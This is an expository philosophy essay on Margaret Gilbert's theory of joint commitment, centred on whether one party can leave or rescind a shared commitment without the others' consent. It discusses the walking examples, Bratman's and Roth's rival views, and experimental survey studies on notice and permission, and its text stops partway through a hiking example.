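# Joint commitments and the unwilling member: dissent, exit and rescission

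## What a joint commitment is and why one member cannot cancel it

A joint commitment is a commitment that two or more people make together and that binds them, as one, to do, intend or believe something. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, uses the phrase as a technical term and has worked on the idea since her book *On Social Facts* (1989). It belongs to the study of collective intentionality, where philosophers ask what people are talking about when they say that "we" are moving house or that "we" think the bridge is unsafe. Gilbert thinks joint commitments underlie much of this talk, and she also finds them in agreements, social conventions and citizens' political obligations.

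The idea implies that people who are jointly committed can, as a rule, end the commitment only together. A member who changes her mind stays bound until the others agree, even if her leaving would hurt nobody. Many other philosophers resist this consequence.

### How two people come to be committed

Larry and Meg intend to paint the living room tomorrow. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) uses the pair only to raise a puzzle about whose intention this is, but their case is simple enough to illustrate the whole account. Suppose on Friday evening Larry said "Shall we paint the living room tomorrow?" and Meg said "Yes, let's."

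According to *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), that exchange was enough to commit them jointly. Each openly expressed a personal readiness to be jointly committed with the other, and they did so under common knowledge, which means roughly that each knows what has happened, knows that the other knows, and so on. They did not need to sign anything or even speak. In one of Gilbert's examples, a third person tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details of the trip, and they now share an intention without having made an agreement.

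Larry offers his part of a joint commitment, which comes into being only if Meg supplies hers. When she does, a single commitment binds them both. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, rejects the reading of their exchange as a pair of conditional promises, each of the form "I will if you will".

Their joint commitment constrains the two of them as one. There is now something they collectively ought to do, all else being equal, and Gilbert adds that personal inclinations and desires are not enough to outweigh it. If Larry wakes on Saturday wanting to go to the beach, that desire is not enough, though an ill child might be. The "ought" here is not a moral one. Gilbert explains it through Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks in the other direction and then realises what she has done. Her decision may have been a whim with nothing in particular in its favour,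 but she had not changed it, so she has made a mistake by her own standards.

Larry and Meg are committed to endorse their goal of painting the room "as a body", which means that their separate actions are to imitate, as far as they can, those of a single holder of that goal. If the plan is for a single coat and Meg has already done the north wall, Larry should not paint it again. If he makes a reasonable proposal about who fetches the paint, she is already under some pressure to accept it, or at least not to turn it down capriciously. But neither of them has to want the room painted, and one member's change of heart does not end the joint commitment. Meg may privately have resolved to give up after one wall, and it is still true that they intend to paint the room.

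### Why it takes everyone to end it

Sophia decided to have lunch on her own, so she can rescind that decision on her own by changing her mind. Larry has an individual commitment to do his share of the painting, but he did not create it by himself. It derives from his joint commitment with Meg, and in Gilbert's account the parties' individual commitments begin and end with the joint one, so Larry cannot cancel his while leaving Meg's in place.

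The argument for the need to end it together can be put in five steps:

1. Only whoever created a commitment of the will can rescind it.
2. Larry did not create the joint commitment, and neither did Meg. The two of them created it together, by their matching expressions of readiness.
3. So neither can rescind it alone. Both must take part.
4. Larry's individual commitment exists only through the joint one, so he cannot cancel that alone either.
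5. If he stops painting without Meg's agreement, he fails to fulfil a commitment that is still in force, and in that respect he is at fault.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which is less secure than it looks. Gilbert presents it as a feature that joint commitments share with personal ones. But Sophia both made her commitment and is the only person bound by it, so her case fits equally well with a rival principle, that anyone bound by a commitment may release herself from it. Nor does everything that takes two people to do take two to undo. For example, one person can drop a piano that took two to lift. The argument needs support from how people treat a partner who simply stops. Gilbert does begin from such observations, mostly about people out walking, and offers joint commitment as the best explanation of them.

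Gilbert uses the same observations against her main rival, Michael Bratman, who builds a shared intention out of interlocking personal intentions of the form "I intend that we paint the room". A person can drop a personal intention at will, so Gilbert argues that one change of mind would end a shared intention built this way. She thinks shared intentions are harder to end than that. Bratman accepts that partners often have obligations to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry explains that he traces these obligations to a moral principle about living up to expectations that one has deliberately created. On his view, whether Larry may leave depends on what he has led Meg to expect.

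According to Gilbert, unless there are special background understandings, the parties can change a shared intention, rescind it, or release any one party from taking part only if everyone concurs.

A background understanding is something that all the parties take for granted from the start and that changes the default. If Meg had said on Friday that she would help but would stop whenever she had had enough, and Larry had said that this was fine, she could just stop. Gilbert treats such a partner as having concurred in advance, so the exception is consistent with the principle that everyone must agree. But if people turn out to tolerate a sudden departure, a defender of the rule can always say that they must have had an understanding, and then no observation could count against the rule. The rule has content only where the understanding can be identified on independent grounds, such as what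 the parties said beforehand.

Gilbert also reasons that because the parties made the commitment together, they jointly determined how all of them ought to behave, and each is therefore in a position to call any of them to order. Meg can demand that Larry keep painting and can rebuke him if he does not. This is what it means for him to have a directed obligation, one that he owes to her in particular. A passer-by who looks through the window and sees him put down the brush may think badly of him but has no such claim.

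Standing is the authority to demand, rebuke or release, and it differs from both power and justification. A robber with a gun can make someone hand over money without having the standing to demand it. A person can also have standing that she ought not to use. Gilbert imagines someone so sensitive to criticism that a rebuke would cause a grave physical crisis. Her partner has the standing to rebuke her, but in most circumstances would be wrong to do so. One of the most disputed parts of the theory is that standing survives even when the joint project is wicked or one party agreed under threat.

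Critics have asked what kind of obligation this could be. Seumas Miller, who has a rival theory of joint action, argues in his review of Gilbert's 2014 essay collection, *Joint Commitment*, that her obligations are not moral and do not come from law, convention or friendship, yet breaking one is more than a mere error like Sophia's. He doubts that any other kind of obligation is left. When two people have made an agreement, he thinks the agreement is the obvious source of whatever they owe each other, and joint commitment looks superfluous. If he is right, Larry may well be bound to Meg, but only by the ordinary moral force of an agreement, so moral considerations that weaken that force would also weaken his obligation. In Gilbert's theory, such considerations can outweigh the obligation but cannot weaken it.

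Miller also doubts that expressions of readiness can create a joint commitment, as Gilbert claims, since saying that one is ready to commit oneself is not yet committing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related charge of circularity. According to this charge, exchanging such expressions seems to be something people already do together, and so seems to presuppose the joint commitment it was meant to create. Gilbert can answer Miller that in the joint case the matching expressions are the act of committing. The circularity charge is harder to answer, but it is an objection to her account of how joint commitments begin. The rule about ending a joint commitment could survive on another account, provided that the parties were still its joint authors.

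### Larger groups and commitments that others make for them

A joint commitment forms only when everyone involved has expressed readiness for it, and it can be rescinded only if everyone takes part. One unwilling person can therefore block either step. Before the commitment exists, this veto protects anyone who does not want to be bound, but afterwards it lets anyone who wants the commitment to continue keep the others bound.

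The requirement that every member agree to rescind a joint commitment is mild for two people but becomes severe as the group grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member would agree with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them agree is then about 35 per cent for ten people and about half of one per cent for fifty. Newcomers make rescission harder still. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) allows a person to join an existing joint commitment if all the pertinent parties express readiness for that, and rescission then requires her agreement too.

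Large groups rarely work by unanimity, and Gilbert's theory allows for other methods. In the basic case, described so far, each party expresses readiness for the very commitment in question. In a non-basic case, the parties have expressed readiness for something more general: to be jointly committed, within certain limits, through some process, such as one member's decisions. Larry might say "You choose the colour" and Meg might agree to choose. If she then picks a green that he detests, they are jointly committed to green, even though he would have refused it had she proposed it, because he agreed to let her choose.

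This can happen on a large scale. Gilbert imagines a group whose members are jointly committed to accept that a man called Rex is to set its goals. Some members voted against him and took every legal step to prevent his election, and some do not know that he has set a particular goal. The goal is still the group's, and these members are still party to the commitment behind it. Voting against Rex is therefore different from refusing to be bound by the vote. An unwilling member could have vetoed the procedure when the group adopted it. Once it is in place, she cannot withdraw Rex's authority by herself, because that authority rests on a basic joint commitment of everyone in the group.

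Gilbert stipulates that the members accepted the arrangement. In real groups, whether they accepted it is often disputed, particularly for people who were born into the group or joined without reading the rules. Her examples concern procedures for making commitments, but nothing in the theory prevents a group from agreeing at the start that a majority may end a commitment, or that anyone may leave on a month's notice. Her rule already allows background understandings of this kind.

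### Dissent, breach, exit, release and rescission

People use "getting out" of a commitment to describe several different acts. These are easier to tell apart with three people, so the painting example now includes a neighbour, Nora.

If Nora thinks green is a mistake and says so repeatedly but goes on painting, she dissents. She rejects what the group is committed to while remaining a member. Gilbert notes that a member's protest may not count as acting against the commitment, and that even if it did, it would not necessarily put the protester outside the group. Dissent is more awkward when the group is committed to a view, because the commitment then also covers what members say.

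If Nora fails to turn up, she breaches the commitment. The effect of a breach on the commitment is not obvious, and Gilbert has written little about it. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, by Andersen and Andersen, collects her scattered remarks. She tends to think that a breach generally makes the commitment voidable by the remaining parties but does not end it at once, so Larry and Meg may call off the painting or hold Nora to it. There are exceptions. If two people agree that one will come to the beach today and the other will come to the cinema tomorrow, and the first stays at home, the second is free. In both cases the breach gives an advantage to those who kept the commitment, and Nora cannot count on it to free her.

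Exit means that Nora stops being a party, whether or not Larry and Meg continue. Under the default rule, she needs both of them to agree. An exit right, which would let her leave without their agreement, has to come from another source, such as a background understanding or the law. With only two parties, exit is hard to distinguish from ending the commitment, because nobody can be jointly committed alone.

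Only the person who is owed something can release the person who owes it. Meg may give up her own claim by telling Nora not to worry about Saturday on her account, but Nora still owes the work to Larry. Writing about collective belief, Gilbert says that a party can waive her right in the sense of deciding not to enforce it, but the right itself lasts as long as the belief does. If the same holds for painting, Nora still owes Meg the work too, and Meg has only chosen not to press her. Larry and Meg would both have to agree to release Nora completely.

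Rescission ends the joint commitment itself. If Larry, Meg and Nora decide to forget about the living room, none of them is bound from then on. Gilbert concedes that the word "rescission" fits less well when a commitment developed without an agreement, since it suggests a single event at a particular time.

Gilbert holds that a member may still be justified, all things considered, in not conforming to a joint commitment that nobody has rescinded, and that morality may permit or even require a member to stop without the others' agreement. She also observes that people who are unable to go on usually just say so, and that their partners are expected to accept it. If Larry's father is taken to hospital on Saturday morning, Larry should go. In Gilbert's theory he is still committed to painting the room, and Meg still has the standing to complain, though she would be wrong to do so.

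Some philosophers still find the rule too strong. One alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Abraham Roth, would let each participant revise or drop a shared intention when circumstances change, and the others would have to abide by the change unless they thought it a mistake. Andersen and Andersen try to meet the complaint while keeping the rule. In their example, Alex, Brian and Corinne have committed themselves to cooking lasagne at Brian's house, and a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. They prefer to say that the danger morally obliges Brian to waive his right to rebuke his guests. The guests can then stay away without rebuke, and this dissolves the commitment because Brian has nobody left to cook with. Andersen and Andersen don't say that the storm itself ends the commitment, because if Alex lived in Brian's building, those two could still cook,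 and whether Corinne broke a commitment by staying at home would depend on where Alex lived. On their account, a joint commitment can dissolve without everyone's agreement, even though rescinding it requires everyone. This explains how such commitments can lapse without a meeting to end them. But it also means that Alex and Corinne, strictly speaking, breach the commitment by staying away, even though nobody could reasonably expect them to come. Critics who found the original rule too strong are unlikely to find that much easier to accept.

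## Two people on a walk: must one ask before leaving?

Gilbert takes most of her evidence about leaving from people out walking together, where little is at stake. The partners need not have signed anything, they may barely know each other, and if one leaves, the other can usually go on alone. If a walker still needs her companion's agreement to leave, the reason can hardly be a contract or the harm of being left.

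### Three walks

Gilbert (1990) begins *Walking Together* with Sue Jones, who is walking alone on Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak, Jack Smith, starts walking about a foot away from her. Each would like to go on walking beside the other, but they are not yet out on a walk together, and Gilbert asks what is missing. She first supposes that their wishes are common knowledge between them. Then she has Jack say that his goal is to go on walking in Sue's company, and Sue reply that hers is to go on walking in his. Gilbert thinks that something is still missing, and to show what it is, she imagines that Jack draws ahead.

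If the two are really walking together, Sue may call out "Jack!" with some impatience, or catch up and tell him to slow down. If they have only disclosed their goals, she can predict that he will slow down and may think him foolish if he doesn't, but she is not entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert considers whether prudence or morality could supply the entitlement. Jack has a prudential reason to wait for Sue, since he wants her company, but his acting against his own interests would not by itself give her a right to complain. He might also have a moral duty to wait, for instance if staying together would produce the most happiness. But Jack could fail to see any such duty and still know that he is out on a walk with Sue and has to keep to her pace. In Gilbert's view, the entitlement comes from a short exchange in which Jack asks whether he may join Sue and she says she would like some company.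 Each has then offered his or her will to a pool dedicated to their walking together, and from then on "no one can release himself from the commitment".

Gilbert's claim that neither walker can release himself from the commitment goes further than her example. Jack walks too fast, but he does not leave. Sue's right to call him back shows at most that he owes her something while the walk lasts. He might still be free to end it, just as a tenant who owes rent every month may give notice. In 1990 Gilbert included the ban on releasing oneself in her description of how the two wills are bound, and she offered no separate observation to support it.

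Gilbert gave an example in 2022. José and Marta are walking to the bank when José tells her, "I'm going back home". Gilbert says Marta may well feel that he is out of line and should have obtained her concurrence before settling on this plan. Gilbert's general rule is that leaving without fault requires the others' agreement, unless the parties have some special background understanding. This rule may be called the concurrence condition.

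Gilbert's third pair has such an understanding. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along together as they talk, both understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both. When Patty says "I'm stopping here", Fred is unlikely to mind. Gilbert adds that he might have a say if Patty wanted to stay with him. If she asks how far he is going, hears that it is Central Park and says she will go there too, she is proposing something new and needs his concurrence, which he gives with a possibly uneasy "O-kay".

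Gilbert argues that joint commitment best explains four observations about people who act together. They have obligations to one another, and they need one another's concurrence to leave. They can have a collective goal that none of them personally wants to reach, and this goal still gives each of them a reason to carry on. She suspects that only joint commitment can ground the kind of obligations they have to one another.

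The observation about José is weak evidence, though, because we cannot tell from Marta's annoyance what would have satisfied her. She may have wanted him to ask, or she may equally have wanted a warning, a reason, or an offer to go with her tomorrow instead. Each fits a different theory of what people owe each other when they act together.

### Expectations and assurances

Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, compares Gilbert's theory with Bratman's and finds that both require much the same of people while they are acting together. On either theory, Jack should find a way to keep walking with Sue. The theories differ over how the arrangement ends. On Bratman's, any party can end it at will, while on Gilbert's it lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to drop it. José's departure is therefore a much better test of the two theories than Jack's pace, which does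 little to distinguish them.

Bratman does hold that the partners' intentions depend on each other. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) gives the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together. Each one's intention will last, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. This may be because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help in boarding the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. Of these, only the promises create an obligation. If José and Marta were walking together just for fun and he loses interest, her intention to walk with him lapses too, and he need not have wronged her. In Bratman's view, the obligations that partners commonly have come from assurances, from deliberately leading another person to rely on them, and from general moral pressures to be helpful and courteous. Anyone who claims that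 a particular walker has such an obligation must defend a moral principle that produces it.

The principle Bratman has used for this purpose is Principle F, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon formulated to explain why people must keep their promises. It concerns two people, A and B, and something, X, that A might do. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, gives it in full. It has six conditions:

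1. A freely and deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees to let A off.
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this.
3. A acts in order to make B sure, and has good reason to think that this has worked.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and this intention.

When all six hold, A must do X unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification.

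Let José be A, and let X be walking all the way to the bank. Suppose Marta wanted company because she is carrying a week's takings from her shop, and José assured her he would stay with her to the door. He then needs her consent to go home, as Gilbert holds. Now suppose Marta would be equally happy alone, and José only said that he might as well come along. She wants no assurance and he gives none, so Principle F does not apply. He may owe her a polite word, but he does not need her consent to leave. Bratman's account is therefore as strict as Gilbert's when one partner has given an assurance, but may require very little when neither has.

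Roth also discusses two weaker principles, which Scanlon considered and thought insufficient to explain promises. One forbids getting someone to do something by creating an expectation that one does not intend to meet. If José was sincere when they set out, he satisfies this principle and can turn back owing nothing. The other requires him to prevent any loss that Marta would suffer because he disappoints an expectation he has created. He can do that by warning her, compensating her or walking on, and since the choice is his, Marta cannot count on his company.

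Facundo Alonso, another philosopher of action, gives reliance a larger role. In his view, people who share an intention also rely on one another, and this mutual reliance ordinarily creates moral obligations between them. Marta could then have a claim on José even though he never tried to assure her of anything. Plausibly, what he owes also depends on how she relied on him. If she left her car at home because he was coming, a warning halfway to the bank comes too late, and he might owe her the taxi fare. Notice may be enough if she was only enjoying the conversation.

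Bratman also challenges Gilbert more directly by describing people who share an intention but disclaim any obligations. In his example, two people who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, each insist that their joint activity creates no obligations. He thinks such people could play together in a string quartet, because the players' skill and interlocking plans are enough to explain how they coordinate. Bratman (2008) offers a more ordinary case, in which two people meet by chance in the street, walk together very briefly and then part.

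Gilbert can treat the chance meeting as she treats the case of Patty and Fred. Rand's readers are a harder case because their disclaimer is ambiguous. They may mean that either of them can stop at will, which Gilbert can accept as a background understanding. But they may mean that even while they are playing, neither owes the other anything, including keeping time. Gilbert cannot accept this, because she holds that the parties to any joint commitment are obligated to one another. She would have to say that these players are mistaken about what they owe, or that they are not really playing together. Both answers are awkward for her, because she wants to describe acting together as the participants themselves understand it.

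Gilbert's published reply, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (2022), concerns stability. She imagines a buyer called Dee who wants some human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. One firm builds creatures to Bratman's design. Dee notices that each of them can cancel its own intention, and she worries that a follower of Ayn Rand would quit without any "by your leave". The firm can add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results. Dee instead buys from a rival firm, whose creatures understand that they cannot remove a joint commitment unilaterally and that they risk demands and rebukes if they act against it.

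The story gives a good reason for wanting partners who believe they are bound. It is weaker evidence that humans believe this, or that it is true of them. The second firm's creatures can also walk off in the middle of a quartet, although they will know they are at fault and the others may rebuke them. Creatures who had to give notice and a decent reason before leaving might carry the table just as reliably. Dee is also the owner, so she gains from any arrangement that makes leaving harder and bears none of the burden.

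### A commitment that one may leave

Roth agrees with Gilbert, against Bratman, that partners have a special commitment to each other, but he disagrees with her about whether they may leave. He calls these commitments contralateral because they run from one participant to another. Jack also has an ipsilateral commitment, one to himself, not to stray ahead. When Sue tells Jack to slow down, her criticism is part of the walk in a way that a bystander's is not, much as a person's muttered corrections to herself are part of the job she is doing. Roth doubts that Principle F can explain commitments between partners, because friends often do things together without anyone wanting or offering an assurance, and they are still committed to each other.

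Roth also thinks that both Principle F and Gilbert's rule make leaving too hard. He describes a spectrum of views about withdrawal. At one end, any change of mind is enough. At the other, where he puts both Gilbert and Principle F, the person leaving needs everyone's consent. Between them is the view that each participant is entitled by default to revise the plan or withdraw, but that the others may challenge the decision. On this view José owes Marta a reason, though Roth says it need not be as strong as one that would free him from a promise. A headache would probably be enough. It matters a great deal whether José may still leave if Marta rejects his reason and he is unmoved. If he has to stay until he persuades her, she effectively has a veto. If he may leave anyway, he owes her an explanation, but she doesn't have to accept it.

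Roth also points out that consent does not always resolve the conflict. Two people are painting a house, and one insists on going to buy special brushes. The other believes that the new brushes will work less well than the ones they have and that the shop will be closed anyway, but she gives in, expecting him to discover his mistake. He now has her permission, but what he is doing still conflicts with what she thinks the job requires. Marta might likewise say "Fine, go" in a tone that suggests she still objects.

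The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that more philosophers might accept Gilbert's idea if the commitment allowed unilateral withdrawal. Jack would then owe it to Sue to keep to her pace while he stayed on the walk, and he could end the walk by telling her. Because he would remain committed until he withdrew, he would owe her notice, and silently drifting away would be a breach. This proposal fits everything Gilbert observed about Jack and Sue.

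This view has more trouble explaining why Marta objects even though José has told her that he is leaving. A defender could attribute her reaction to his abruptness or to disappointment. But Gilbert describes a more specific feeling that José should have obtained Marta's agreement before he decided. How many people would share that feeling is partly an empirical question, and researchers have surveyed people about similar cases.

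### What the exception covers

Gilbert can explain most easy exits by a background understanding. She can explain the rest by appealing to incapacity or to a moral permission to leave, which the first section described. She remarks that claims of incapacity are powerful whether or not they are honest. With so many explanations available, it is hard to describe a departure that nobody minds and that would count against her view.

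The charge that the rule is therefore empty fails in the case of Patty and Fred. They met by chance and never settled on a destination, whereas José and Marta were on their way to the bank. We can tell the two cases apart without knowing how Fred or Marta reacts to being left. Gilbert's explanations also have different implications, since Marta has no standing to complain if she and José understood that he may go, but she keeps that standing if he only has a moral reason for going.

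Patty's departure can also be read as no exception. If her goal with Fred was to walk for as long as it suited them both, she completes the walk by stopping, as diners complete a meal, and nobody rescinds anything. Gilbert also mentions a different arrangement, in which one party makes it clear at the outset that she will be ready to rescind as soon as the other says he is. Here the commitment would otherwise have continued, so only this arrangement amounts to a right to leave before the joint activity is finished.

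Jack and Sue are harder to classify. Jack asks to join Sue, she says she would like some company, and neither mentions a destination. Gilbert describes their goal as walking side by side for a roughly specified period. If Sue says "I'm turning back here" after ten minutes, she cannot release herself under the 1990 account, but she probably may go under the standard Gilbert applies to Patty in 2022. If the exception could cover Gilbert's original example this easily, it must cover many ordinary walks.

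A critic could then accept all her verdicts but reverse her default, so that anyone may leave a joint activity unless the parties have understood that they will ask first. Marta and José become the special case, because they had settled on an errand. The two rules differ only where the parties have no understanding about leaving, which is rare among people who know each other or share customs.

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, describe something close to such a case. A store manager stops two strangers and offers each a $500 gift certificate if together they bring four sundae ingredients to checkout five within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the store. The buzzer sounds before the two can talk, and each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same. Suppose one gives up and starts her usual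 shopping. Kopec and Miller hold that the other has no standing to rebuke her, since she never agreed to take part. The strangers have hardly had time to form an understanding about leaving, so Gilbert cannot easily appeal to her exception here.

Kopec and Miller expect Gilbert to insist that a rebuke would be justified. They answer that the deserted shopper could be irritated without being entitled to rebuke the other, and that any entitlement readers sense may come from a moral duty to help others when doing so takes almost no effort. If the prize were only a word of congratulation over the loudspeaker, they think, a rebuke would clearly be unjustified. Gilbert could make a better reply by pointing to the glance. On her account, people can commit themselves jointly by openly expressing readiness, even without an agreement, so the shoppers may have done so as they ran. The deserted shopper,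 standing at the checkout with half the ingredients, would probably feel entitled to ask the other what happened, but it is much less clear that she could complain that the other had left without her permission.

### Asking permission and being refused

Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, grants that people feel bound in the way Gilbert describes and asks whether following Gilbert's rule could be rational. She uses "fair defection" to mean asking for and receiving permission to leave, and she tests it on a prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 3. Tossut borrows from the economist Michael Bacharach the idea that players who identify with their group consider only the group's payoffs rather than their own. In her example the group gets 4 if both cooperate,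 2 if both defect and 0 if only one does.

Suppose the two players are jointly committed to cooperating, and the first considers asking to leave. As an individual, he does best by defecting while his partner cooperates, so he should not ask, because that would warn her. As a member of the group, he has no reason to want to leave, since the group's payoff would fall from 4 to 0. If he asks anyway, his partner should refuse. As an individual, she wants him to keep cooperating while she defects, and as a member of the group, she wants to keep the payoff of 4. Tossut concludes that neither individual nor group rationality supports asking for permission or granting it.

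This result depends largely on the choice of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain by exploiting the other, which is seldom true of a walk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that José would get 4 from going home and 1 from walking on, while Marta would get 2 from walking with him and 1 from walking alone. Together they get 3 if he stays and 5 if he goes, so a group that cared about its total payoff would let him go. Tossut thinks her conclusions apply, with minor changes, to every joint commitment. They would apply to this walk only if the group valued reaching the bank together and gave no weight to what José would gain by leaving.

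Her argument also assumes that a joint commitment eliminates the parties' personal preferences, as some of Gilbert's earlier statements suggest. If so, José could not even want to go home. But in her 2013 book Gilbert says that personal inclinations remain and can conflict with the commitment, and that breaking away is sometimes rational. Tossut doubts that Gilbert can consistently say this. Either the individuals' own payoffs explain what they do, and the joint commitment adds nothing to the explanation, or the group's payoff depends on how its members fare, which Tossut thinks Gilbert's view of groups rules out.

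But people who have made promises often want to get out of them and also believe that they are not free simply to leave. If José is in this position, he has an excellent reason to ask, because Marta's agreement would let him go home without fault. Asking can also help both of them. In one version of the bank example, Gilbert imagines each walker privately planning to wreck the trip, Marta by picking a quarrel halfway and José by complaining about his knee. If either had asked, both could have gone home.

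Tossut's problem is more serious for Marta, since Gilbert's rule lets her refuse but gives no guidance on when she should. None of the three walks includes a refusal. José announces that he is going, and Patty has no need to ask. Suppose that José asks to leave because he is tired, and Marta says she would rather he stayed. In Gilbert's theory he is still committed, and he is at fault in that respect if he leaves, unless he is too tired to go on. On the intermediate view that Roth describes, he may well be free to go once he has given his reason and listened to her objection. Marta's annoyance at the original announcement is good evidence that José owed her a hearing. To support the further claim that he needed her consent, Gilbert would have to find that people still think he is bound after he has asked and she has refused.

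## Experiments on leaving a shared activity

We can't tell from Marta's annoyance at José what would have satisfied her. Researchers have asked more than a thousand adults about departures like his, and have staged them in front of young children. Their results bear on three claims. The first is that people think it wrong to leave a partner without a word. The second is that they expect only notice, so a partner who says she is leaving has done enough. The third is that they expect her to ask for consent, and to stay if she doesn't get it.

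Only the claim about consent is Gilbert's concurrence condition, and evidence for the other two does little to support it. People who condemn a silent departure may object only to the silence, and those who expect notice may think the leaver owes nothing more. To show that people require consent, an experiment needs a partner who announces her departure without asking for consent, or one who asks and is refused.

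### Strangers on Fifth Avenue

*Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2019) reports six online studies of American adults. Two of them used a short story based on Bratman's chance meeting in the street. In the control version, two people happen to walk beside each other down Fifth Avenue from 65th Street until one "peels off" at 59th. In another version, they spot each other at 65th Street and briefly walk together, chatting. In a livelier version, they also laugh and keep pace. Each participant read one version.

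A group of 171 people rated, from 0 to 6, whether a person who leaves should notify the other. Their ratings were much higher when the two had been walking together than when they had merely been side by side. Laughing and keeping pace made no significant difference. Another 160 people rated whether the person who stays has the right to "call out" the one who leaves. The median rating was 0 for the control version and only 1 for the brief walk.

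Participants saw a clear duty to give notice but little right to complain, which is odd because the two go together in Gilbert's theory. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that participants were judging whether a rebuke would be justified, not whether anyone had the standing to give one. But participants were asked about a right, which sounds more like standing. A simpler explanation is that it is unclear from the story whether the leaver spoke, and participants who imagined a goodbye would have had nothing to complain about.

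Another pair of studies specified that the person leaving said nothing. Will's car has broken down, and Alexander, a passer-by, helps him push it and then leaves without a word. The 153 people who rated whether Alexander should notify Will gave a median of 4 if he had pushed for a few seconds and 3.5 if he had offered his help aloud and pushed for many minutes. If he had walked past without helping, the median was 0. They did not think he was more obliged to help Will in one version than in another, so the duty to give notice seems to have come from the pushing. When 152 other people rated how acceptable it would be for Will to call "Hey, where are you going?", the versions differed less, and the overall comparison fell just short of statistical significance. Will's question is hardly a rebuke, but even that may have seemed ungrateful after Alexander had helped him.

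The last of the six studies used two scenarios set at a cash machine. In the first, the machine malfunctions and sprays out banknotes, and one of the two people in the queue catches a few and leaves. In the second, two people are breaking into the machine at night when the one holding the bag leaves. The 101 participants' median rating for the duty to notify was 0 in the first case and 5 in the second, although they thought the behaviour in both cases was wrong. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar take this as evidence that the duty is not an ordinary moral one, since morally the burglar ought to stop as quickly as possible. But he can stop at once and still tell his accomplice, who may be caught if he goes on working alone. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar did not ask participants whether the burglar needed permission to leave, or whether he ought to have finished the job.

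The 2019 studies are good evidence that people expect notice when a partner leaves, and weaker evidence that they think someone whose partner leaves without notice is entitled to complain. The studies were not designed to test whether people think leaving requires the partner's consent, and Gomez-Lavin and Rachar acknowledge that a duty to notify is weaker than the condition Gilbert proposes.

### Asking about permission

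In their follow-up, *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) did test consent. They asked 214 American adults whether the person who leaves has to ask the person who stays for permission. They kept the three versions of the walk and added a fourth, in which the two promise to walk together to 55th Street and one leaves at 59th. The table gives the median ratings, again from 0 to 6.

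| What the two people did | Were they acting together? | Must the leaver seek permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Walked side by side | 1 | 0 |
| Met, walked briefly and chatted | 2.5 | 0 |
| Also laughed and kept pace | 4 | 1 |
| Promised to walk to 55th Street | 4 | 3 |

Permission ratings were significantly higher for the promise version than for the brief walk, and the difference from the livelier walk narrowly missed significance. Walking together without a promise made no significant difference. Even after a promise, the median rating only reached the midpoint of the scale.

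In a second study, 192 people read about the brief walk and answered a question about notice, a question about permission, or both. The median answer was 5 for notice and 1 for permission. The 42 people who answered both questions showed the same gap, so it does not come from comparing different groups. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that most people understand acting together to allow a partner to leave without consent as long as she gives notice, and that a duty to seek permission comes from promising.

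Most of these results are consistent with Gilbert's theory. The two walkers are very like Patty and Fred, so her theory predicts a low rating for permission here too. The promise version differs from the others by adding both a promise and a destination. The study has no version with a destination but no promise, like José and Marta's walk, which is the kind of case where Gilbert's rule and its rivals disagree.

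This defence has a drawback, since a walk that falls under the exception cannot also be evidence for the rule. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar add that Gilbert analyses a promise as a special kind of joint commitment. She uses one idea to explain both promising and acting together, but their participants treated the two differently. Her theory may therefore fit promises better than walks.

Given the high ratings for notice, it seems that even people who may leave whenever they like owe it to each other to say that they are leaving. One would expect this if acting together involved a commitment that each partner could end by announcing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes. Principle F does not explain this duty, because it requires either consent or nothing.

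One result is more encouraging for Gilbert. The 31 people who answered the question about permission before rating how far the walkers were acting together gave a median rating of 2, while every other group gave a median of 4. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar think the question drew attention to a bond that the walkers lacked. But the result suggests that some people treat the freedom to leave without asking as a sign that two people are not fully together, which is close to Gilbert's view. However, the effect was only just significant, and it vanished when participants saw the question about notice at the same time.

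The comparison between notice and permission also has a wording problem. The philosopher Guido Löhr raised it when he discussed the two papers in his *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action* (2022), and Michael and Butterfill restate it in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (2022). The question about notice used "should", while the question about permission used "has to". People can consistently think that they should vote in a local election but don't have to, so the difference in verbs may explain some of the gap between 5 and 1. The objection doesn't apply to the effect of promising, because all four versions of the walk used the same question about permission.

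Gomez-Lavin and Rachar replied in 2023 with further experiments designed to address Löhr's criticisms. They still maintain that there is a duty to notify, and they add that people who violate it are answerable to their partners. Being answerable is a weaker requirement than needing consent, and is closer to the intermediate view that Roth describes.

### Hikers who have both given up

Michael and Butterfill tested a different part of Gilbert's theory, her claim that a shared intention survives a private change of mind. In their story, which they took from Gilbert, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way they meet Pam, who asks how far they are going. Olive answers, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill."

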